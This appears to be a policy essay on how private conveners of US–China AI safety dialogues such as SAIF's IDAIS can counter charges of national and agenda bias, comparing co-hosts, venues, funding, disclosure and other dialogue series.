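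Chu was defending talks between governments, but her argument partly applies to private dialogues, since American scientists can also learn from their Chinese colleagues. She added, however, that without contact the United States would lose its chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. A private convener who used that argument to win support in Washington would confirm a Chinese guest's worst suspicions. SAIF would have to defend its work in terms both countries could accept, such as preventing accidents that would hurt both.

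Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman both worked in the Obama White House. In Brookings' July 2026 podcast *From Geneva*, they drew on seven years in an unofficial (Track II) dialogue on AI and national security to argue for sustained contact despite the rivalry. They also discussed cyberattacks and biological threats as shared concerns. Their long experience matters because a political crisis can easily stop official talks, as Kimmel's examples show, while unofficial talks can sometimes continue, as the Brookings dialogue with CISS did after the 2022 chip controls. However, Hass and Edelman were defending their own work.

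Kimmel agrees with opponents of talks that China may drag out negotiations to avoid changing anything, and that either government may want a meeting mainly to look responsible. In response, he proposes keeping export controls in the existing economic talks, accepting that the two sides will never agree about censorship, and concentrating on dangers that threaten both.

Much of the expertise on AI is outside government, so Kimmel also wants officials to draw on Track II dialogues while still making the decisions themselves. After the May summit, Washington invited public comments on a proposed US–China Board of Trade, and he suggests doing the same for AI. Officials could ask which safety efforts would be less successful without the other government's involvement. SAIF could then put its advice on the public record, where officials could compare it with the views of AI companies and opponents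 of the dialogues.

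## Arrangements that make a partial convener acceptable

SAIF can give other people a share in the decisions that make sceptics in Beijing and Washington suspicious, since telling sceptics that it is fair is unlikely to win them over. A partner from the other country can help choose the guests, a third country can provide the venue, and participants can propose topics. Organizers of unofficial dialogues can also draw on several donors, state their motives, hire an outside facilitator and invite guests from third countries. Most of these arrangements do more to prevent national bias than agenda bias.

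### A co-host from the other country

A Chinese co-host can tell an American convener whom to invite, object to a draft before the guests read it, and withdraw if the convener ignores its objections. Its ability to protect Chinese participants depends on what it controls, ranging from little influence if it only books the rooms to a veto if it must sign the final text.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, shares formal control of a Track II dialogue on biosecurity with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). Each organization supplies a co-chair. Both co-chairs signed the organizations' *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), according to NTI. NTI is also an advocate, so a mission to reduce catastrophic risk does not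 prevent a convener from sharing control with a Chinese institution. IDAIS had Chinese co-hosts in Beijing and Shanghai, but it is unclear how they divided the work with SAIF.

Sharing control slows decisions, because two institutions have to approve each one. A Chinese co-host may also need permission from officials, who could object to a guest or a topic. American critics who already consider such meetings soft on China would probably like them even less with a state-funded Chinese partner. The co-host may also have a stake in the outcome. Guest and colleagues described the Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the 2024 meeting, as one of the leading developers of advanced AI models, so it was helping to run a discussion of rules it might later have to follow.

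Even a powerful co-host offers little protection against agenda bias if it shares the convener's view of AI risk. For example, Andrew Yao, whose Shanghai institute co-hosted the 2025 meeting, listed the main risks of advanced AI as misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" at a Chinese-run dialogue in July 2026, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG. The first two are the main subjects of IDAIS. His institute was well placed to notice unfair treatment of Chinese guests, but it had little reason to ask why the meeting was about loss of control. An institute that studied employment, or poorer countries' access to AI, would be more likely to ask, but reaching agreement with it would also be harder.

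A co-host from the convener's own side can add to the suspicion. The Ditchley Foundation, which helped to host the first IDAIS meeting, works towards "the renewal of democratic societies, states and alliances", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's press release. Few people in Britain would object to that aim, but an official in Beijing might object strongly, since some of those alliances exist partly to counter China.

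The two countries could also take turns as convener. The July dialogue, organized by the Chinese coalition CnAISDA, attracted more than 70 participants from China and abroad, including science officials from foreign embassies. Westerners who attend such meetings trust their Chinese colleagues as they ask to be trusted at IDAIS. But CnAISDA says that it represents China in its work with foreign institutions, so an American guest could accuse it of national bias with at least as much reason as a Chinese guest could accuse SAIF.

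### Venues and guests from third countries

Guest and colleagues take their advice on venues from Jones. They recommend neutral ground, meaning a place that does not seem to give either side more symbolic control, and suggest Singapore or Switzerland because both have fairly good relations with the United States and China. They also recommend a comfortable venue that is easy to reach and offers opportunities for shared meals and excursions, and they warn that visa problems kept some scientists from attending Pugwash meetings.

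Visa problems might still keep some Chinese guests from attending an IDAIS meeting in the United States, however fair its organizers were. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), participants in another unofficial dialogue asked Washington to make it easier for Chinese scholars of AI and semiconductors to attend conferences and to stop refusing them visas without good reason.

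Scientists who meet at a neutral venue can lose access to the people they want to influence. In Beijing they met senior Chinese officials, but in Venice the second-day audience was policymakers, other experts and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, according to EIN Presswire's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). Robinson could publicize the proposals but could not put them into effect in China or the United States.

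The choice of venue does not affect bias in the agenda. The first day in Venice included sessions on early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. All four assume that AI is a serious danger and address how to manage it, and holding them in Singapore would not have changed that.

A venue in a third country may not be neutral. London, for example, is the capital of an American ally. Inviting participants from third countries raises the same problem, because many of the best qualified come from countries allied with the United States. Guest and colleagues expect such participants to make a meeting feel less like a contest between two powers. Third countries also have expertise, and outsiders sometimes consider a forum of a few great powers illegitimate. But a wider mix of nationalities makes agreement harder.

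Guest and colleagues cite a count of the ten countries that produce the most AI research. Apart from the United States and China, only India is not a clear American ally. Imagine a dialogue with four Americans, four Chinese and one guest from each of four other countries, which the organizers draw at random from the remaining eight. There is an even chance that India will not be among them:

7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 1/2.

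If the third countries invited for balance were all US allies, the four Chinese participants would sit with eight people from the United States and its allies, and the meeting would be more lopsided than it would have been without the third countries.

The guide recommends inviting people from neutral countries or countries friendly to China, although some of them may know less about the subject. These guests could also reduce agenda bias, but only if their priorities differ from the convener's. Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada, makes IDAIS less purely Sino-American, but he shares the convener's concern and is one of the best-known scientists warning about extreme risk.

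### Mixed funding

A convener is safer with several donors than with one because it can offend any one of them and still keep running. If five donors each pay a fifth of the budget, losing one leaves 80% of the money. SAIF's largest known donor provided 72% of its known grants, and losing a donor who pays that share of the budget could end the series.

Five foundations that all want to reduce extreme AI risk might all withdraw if the convener shifted its focus to unemployment. Protection against agenda bias would therefore require some money from donors with other priorities, such as a foundation that works on labour or economic development.

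A convener accused of national bias could ask each country's institutions to pay for their own delegation, so that Chinese participants would owe nothing to American donors. But this might reassure Beijing while alarming Washington, because money from a Chinese institution might ultimately come from the state, and critics in Washington have already attacked American campaigners for accepting foreign donations.

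Several small grants also take more work than one large one. Each donor wants its own reports and can ask for changes at each renewal. The Packard Foundation's two grants for IDAIS each cover only 12 months. With a few donors on similar terms, SAIF could avoid depending on any one of them but could spend much of the year applying for money.

### A statement of motives

Guest and colleagues advise facilitators to be open about why they took the role, because participants who later discover an unexpected motive will trust them less. They also relay Jones's advice that a facilitator with a strong view should express it.

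Disclosure is the easiest arrangement to make, and one of the few aimed mainly at agenda bias. It doesn't remove the bias, but it lets participants take it into account. A guest who knows that the host fears loss of control over AI can ask for evidence against that risk as well as for it. Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* openly states the aim of minimizing extreme AI risks, so anyone who reads it before accepting an invitation can hardly claim that the organization hid its purpose.

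A guest still cannot tell from a statement this general where the organization stands on particular policies. Two organizations could share SAIF's mission and disagree about export controls, open models or a pause in development. A more useful disclosure, sent with the invitation, would list the organization's donors, the policies it or its leaders have publicly supported, and the staff who expect to sign the joint statement.

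Openness could also narrow the range of views among the guests, because sceptics who learn exactly what the host believes may decide that the trip is not worth it. Disclosure is almost useless against a charge of national bias, because an organization that secretly favoured one country would also say that it was fair to both.

### An outside facilitator

At the first IDAIS meeting, FAR.AI both organized and facilitated the discussion. A convener could instead raise the money and invite the guests, but have someone with no position on AI risk chair the discussion. The convener's experts would then speak as participants, and others could contradict them without challenging the chair.

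An experienced mediator would help against both charges once the meeting had begun, and should notice if one delegation speaks much less than the other or if the group keeps returning to the host's favourite proposal. But the mediator arrives after the convener has chosen the subject and the guests. If all the guests agree that catastrophe is likely, even a perfectly fair chair can't ensure that dissenting views are heard.

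A chair from outside the field may also overlook misunderstandings about technical terms. Participants in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' dialogue agreed that the two countries use the word "safety" differently. A chair who did not know this could announce an agreement that did not exist. One scientist from each country could sit beside the chair to explain such differences and supply research findings, though someone would still have to choose the scientists.

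A facilitator who depends on the convener for the next contract has a reason to please it. Splitting the fee between the co-hosts, or contracting for several meetings in advance, would reduce that pressure.

### An agenda agreed by both sides

The Biden administration held one AI dialogue with China. Ryan Hass, a former Obama official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua, calls it "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. He wants both governments to agree on these before they next meet. The same preparation would help unofficial meetings, where an unexpected topic can look like a trap.

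Guest and colleagues want participants to have a sense of "co-creating" the results, which could mean several things, including a right to refuse topics or a right to propose them. Refusing topics protects each country from embarrassment, but delegations can correct a narrow agenda only by proposing topics of their own. If the convener proposes six topics, all about extreme risk, and each delegation may strike out two, at least two will remain, all still about extreme risk. If each delegation may instead add two topics, up to four of the ten could be about something else.

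Both rights have drawbacks. Delegations can use refusals to keep the most important disagreements, such as export controls or military AI, off the agenda. They can also add so many items that participants discuss everything superficially, which is why Guest and colleagues preferred a narrow scope.

The right to propose topics also fails if the convener has chosen delegates who share its priorities, because they may propose only another session on loss of control. The right works better if someone else, such as a co-host with different interests, selects at least some of the delegates.

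### Conveners founded for other purposes

Several dialogues between Chinese and Western AI experts have hosts that were not founded to reduce extreme AI risk. The longest-running of the four compared here is between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). R. David Edelman, a Brookings-side participant, says it takes place in a context of mutual interest but not mutual trust.

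The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund, a Chinese investment fund. Its eighth round took place in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. The delegations included former officials, scholars and people from industry.

The Singaporean government organizes a third series, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which met for the second time on 18–19 May 2026. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries then helped with the resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026).

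The fourth convener is the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization that works mainly on conflicts in the Middle East. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that the group had brought people from American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to Geneva for confidential talks with Chinese experts.

| Host | Funder | Subject | Participants | Output | Bias of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
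| Brookings and CISS | Brookings has many donors; who pays for the dialogue is unconfirmed | AI and national security | Former officials and experts | Essays and glossaries; ideas for governments | Towards dangers that arise between states |
| National Committee and China-U.S. Green Fund | Unconfirmed | Chips, AI, wireless networks, official talks | Two delegations of former officials, scholars and industry figures | Consensus agreement with recommendations | Towards trade and investment |
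| Government of Singapore | Organized by the government; any other funding is unconfirmed | Research on AI safety; management of AI agents | Scientists, companies, officials and non-profits | Long public report on research priorities | Towards wider adoption of AI; AI-risk groups also help to run it |
| Shaikh Group | Unconfirmed | Safety of AI models | AI companies and Chinese experts | No known joint statement | Possibly towards the companies whose attendance it needs |

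Brookings is less open than SAIF to the charge of campaigning on AI risk, but more open to the charge of being close to the American government, since Hass and Edelman both worked in the White House. Their counterparts at CISS also have official connections, so neither side can complain much. Both institutions study security, so their dialogue concentrates on matters such as unintended conflict. A researcher worried about jobs would find it no more relevant than IDAIS.

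The National Committee's dialogue has the widest range of subjects, including jobs, education and data as well as safety. Its participants also asked both governments to license more chips for civilian use and wanted pilot projects for Chinese batteries and robots in the United States. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association. An American who favoured strict export controls could reasonably see this as a meeting of people who would gain from looser ones.

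Those participants nevertheless recommended a high-level dialogue on "loss of control" among leading AI laboratories and safety experts, free from "bilateral pressures". They also wanted the two countries to promote red lines for AI safety, much as the IDAIS scientists had in Beijing. This is good evidence that interest in loss of control extends beyond the organizations founded to prevent it, but weaker evidence that the participants reached the idea independently, because IDAIS had been publicizing red lines for more than a year.

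Singapore's exchange seems to answer the charge of national bias best. It took place in one of the countries that Guest and colleagues recommend, a government hosted it, and the contributors included people from Huawei, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. But the 14-member steering committee included all four founders of IDAIS, along with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. These two organizations also supplied three of the seven secretariat members and three of the seven writing coordinators.

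The result was broader than any IDAIS statement. Casper and Mindermann's summary covers images of child abuse, harm to mental health and unreliable AI agents, as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A government host or a larger group of contributors may have widened the scope. The exchange was still about safety research, which the Singaporean government has its own reason to like. Casper and Mindermann say that doubts about safety are holding back adoption, so progress would also help businesses that sell or use AI.

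The Shaikh Group had experience of difficult negotiations and no known position on extreme AI risk. However, talks about the safety of AI models are hard to hold without the companies that build them, and those companies have products to protect. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders also cannot easily judge whether the organizers gave the Chinese experts an equal part. Mediators have since become more involved in the technical meetings. The Singapore report lists a staff member of the HD Centre, a mediation organization in Geneva, among its contributors.

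### The London meeting of IDAIS

The IDAIS meeting in London used some of these arrangements, but several were weaker than they first appear.

| Arrangement | In London | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Co-host from the other country | No, the co-host was the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | National and agenda bias |
| Third-country venue | Yes, the Royal Society | National bias, because Britain is an American ally |
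| Third-country participants | Yes, including Bengio from Canada | National bias, if the others also came mostly from allied countries |
| Mixed funding | Partly; SAIF's known donors are American foundations | National and agenda bias |
| Open statement of motives | Yes, in SAIF's published mission | Agenda bias, which disclosure reveals but does not remove |
| Outside facilitator | Unconfirmed | National and agenda bias |
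| Agenda agreed by both sides | Unconfirmed | National and agenda bias |

The choice of co-host did least to reassure a sceptic, because the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was neither Chinese nor detached from the subject. Its work is useful, but it is an advocate. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) includes helping governments to manage "systemic risk" from advanced AI in the initiative's role. The initiative's *Autumn Newsletter* describes how it added three panels on AI safety to a summit programme in Geneva, so that people it thought the organizers would otherwise have overlooked could be heard.

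Yao and Zhang partly made up for the lack of a Chinese co-host. As founders of the series, they could object to a topic or a draft with more authority than an ordinary guest. If they also helped to set the agenda, perhaps during SAIF's visit to Tsinghua in March, SAIF could remove some of the doubt about its impartiality simply by saying so publicly.

The choice of subject probably did more to counter national bias than the venue or the co-host. The signatories gave the United States and China a common opponent in non-state actors and the same special responsibility for coordination. In the English text that Tsinghua AIR published, they also recommend that leading AI countries develop "domestic capacity" to test models. Each government would examine dangerous systems itself, without admitting inspectors from the other. A Chinese official worried about foreign access to Chinese laboratories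 would find this much easier to accept than international inspections.

The choice of subject also somewhat reduced the risk of agenda bias. NTI and CACDA had warned about the misuse of biology by non-state actors two months earlier, and Hass and Edelman of Brookings also count such threats among the two countries' shared concerns, so SAIF was not alone in its worry. But these organizations may have influenced one another, and all of them work on security or catastrophic risk, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from a trade body or a development agency would be.

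A sceptic could still ask who chose the topic, who wrote the first draft and who chaired the sessions. SAIF could publish the answers without breaking confidentiality, because they would not reveal what any participant said. Someone who thought the three days should have gone to unemployment or unequal access would be harder to satisfy, because changing the venue, the funding or the chair would not be enough without changing the agenda.

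### The case for a convener with a view

Some supporters of AI-risk organizations would object that a convener with no opinion might not know enough to run these meetings, or might lose interest. The National Committee's agreement partly supports this objection. Its participants recommended a dialogue on loss of control but wanted laboratories and safety experts to hold it. For their own series, they considered a separate discussion centred on commercial uses of AI, compatible systems, and good business practice on safety and trust.

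The London signatories also went into considerably more detail than the National Committee's participants, who gave each AI safety recommendation a sentence or two. The signatories explained why developers might remove dangerous biological material from training data, why this matters most for models that anyone can download, and why it would only slow the spread of the knowledge. A generalist could not easily have guided that discussion. The comparison is slightly unfair, however, because the National Committee also had to cover chips and wireless networks in the same four days.

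A convener can get technical knowledge from others. Singapore's officials did so by putting scientists on the steering committee and AI-risk organizations in the secretariat. Guest and colleagues also found a precedent in a series of AI ethics workshops that began in 2019 and brought together Eastern and Western participants without focusing on catastrophe.

Commitment is harder for a convener to get from others. Hass says progress in the Brookings dialogue has been uneven, with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing before a sudden improvement. A convener that was only mildly interested might have stopped after one of the bad meetings. Brookings was not founded to address AI risk, but it cares enough about US–China relations to have continued for seven years, so a convener's commitment can come from a different concern.

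A convener with no view is hard to find. The four alternatives to IDAIS have interests in security, trade, AI adoption or mediation itself. An invitee who avoids AI-risk organizations can choose among these biases but will still have to accept one.

The most promising compromise is to separate technical advice from control of the agenda. One or two general institutions would choose the subject and invite the guests, while an organization such as SAIF would supply evidence and experts. The Tsinghua I-AIIG event in Geneva in July 2026 came close to joint hosting on neutral ground. However, nearly 200 people attended, far too many for a confidential discussion, and the co-host, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, is itself concerned with the long-term risks of AI.

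Under such a plan, SAIF would have to give up control over the invitations and the agenda. The hosts might invite scientists who think loss of control is unlikely, or give the topic one session out of eight. If SAIF could overrule them, the charge of agenda bias would return.
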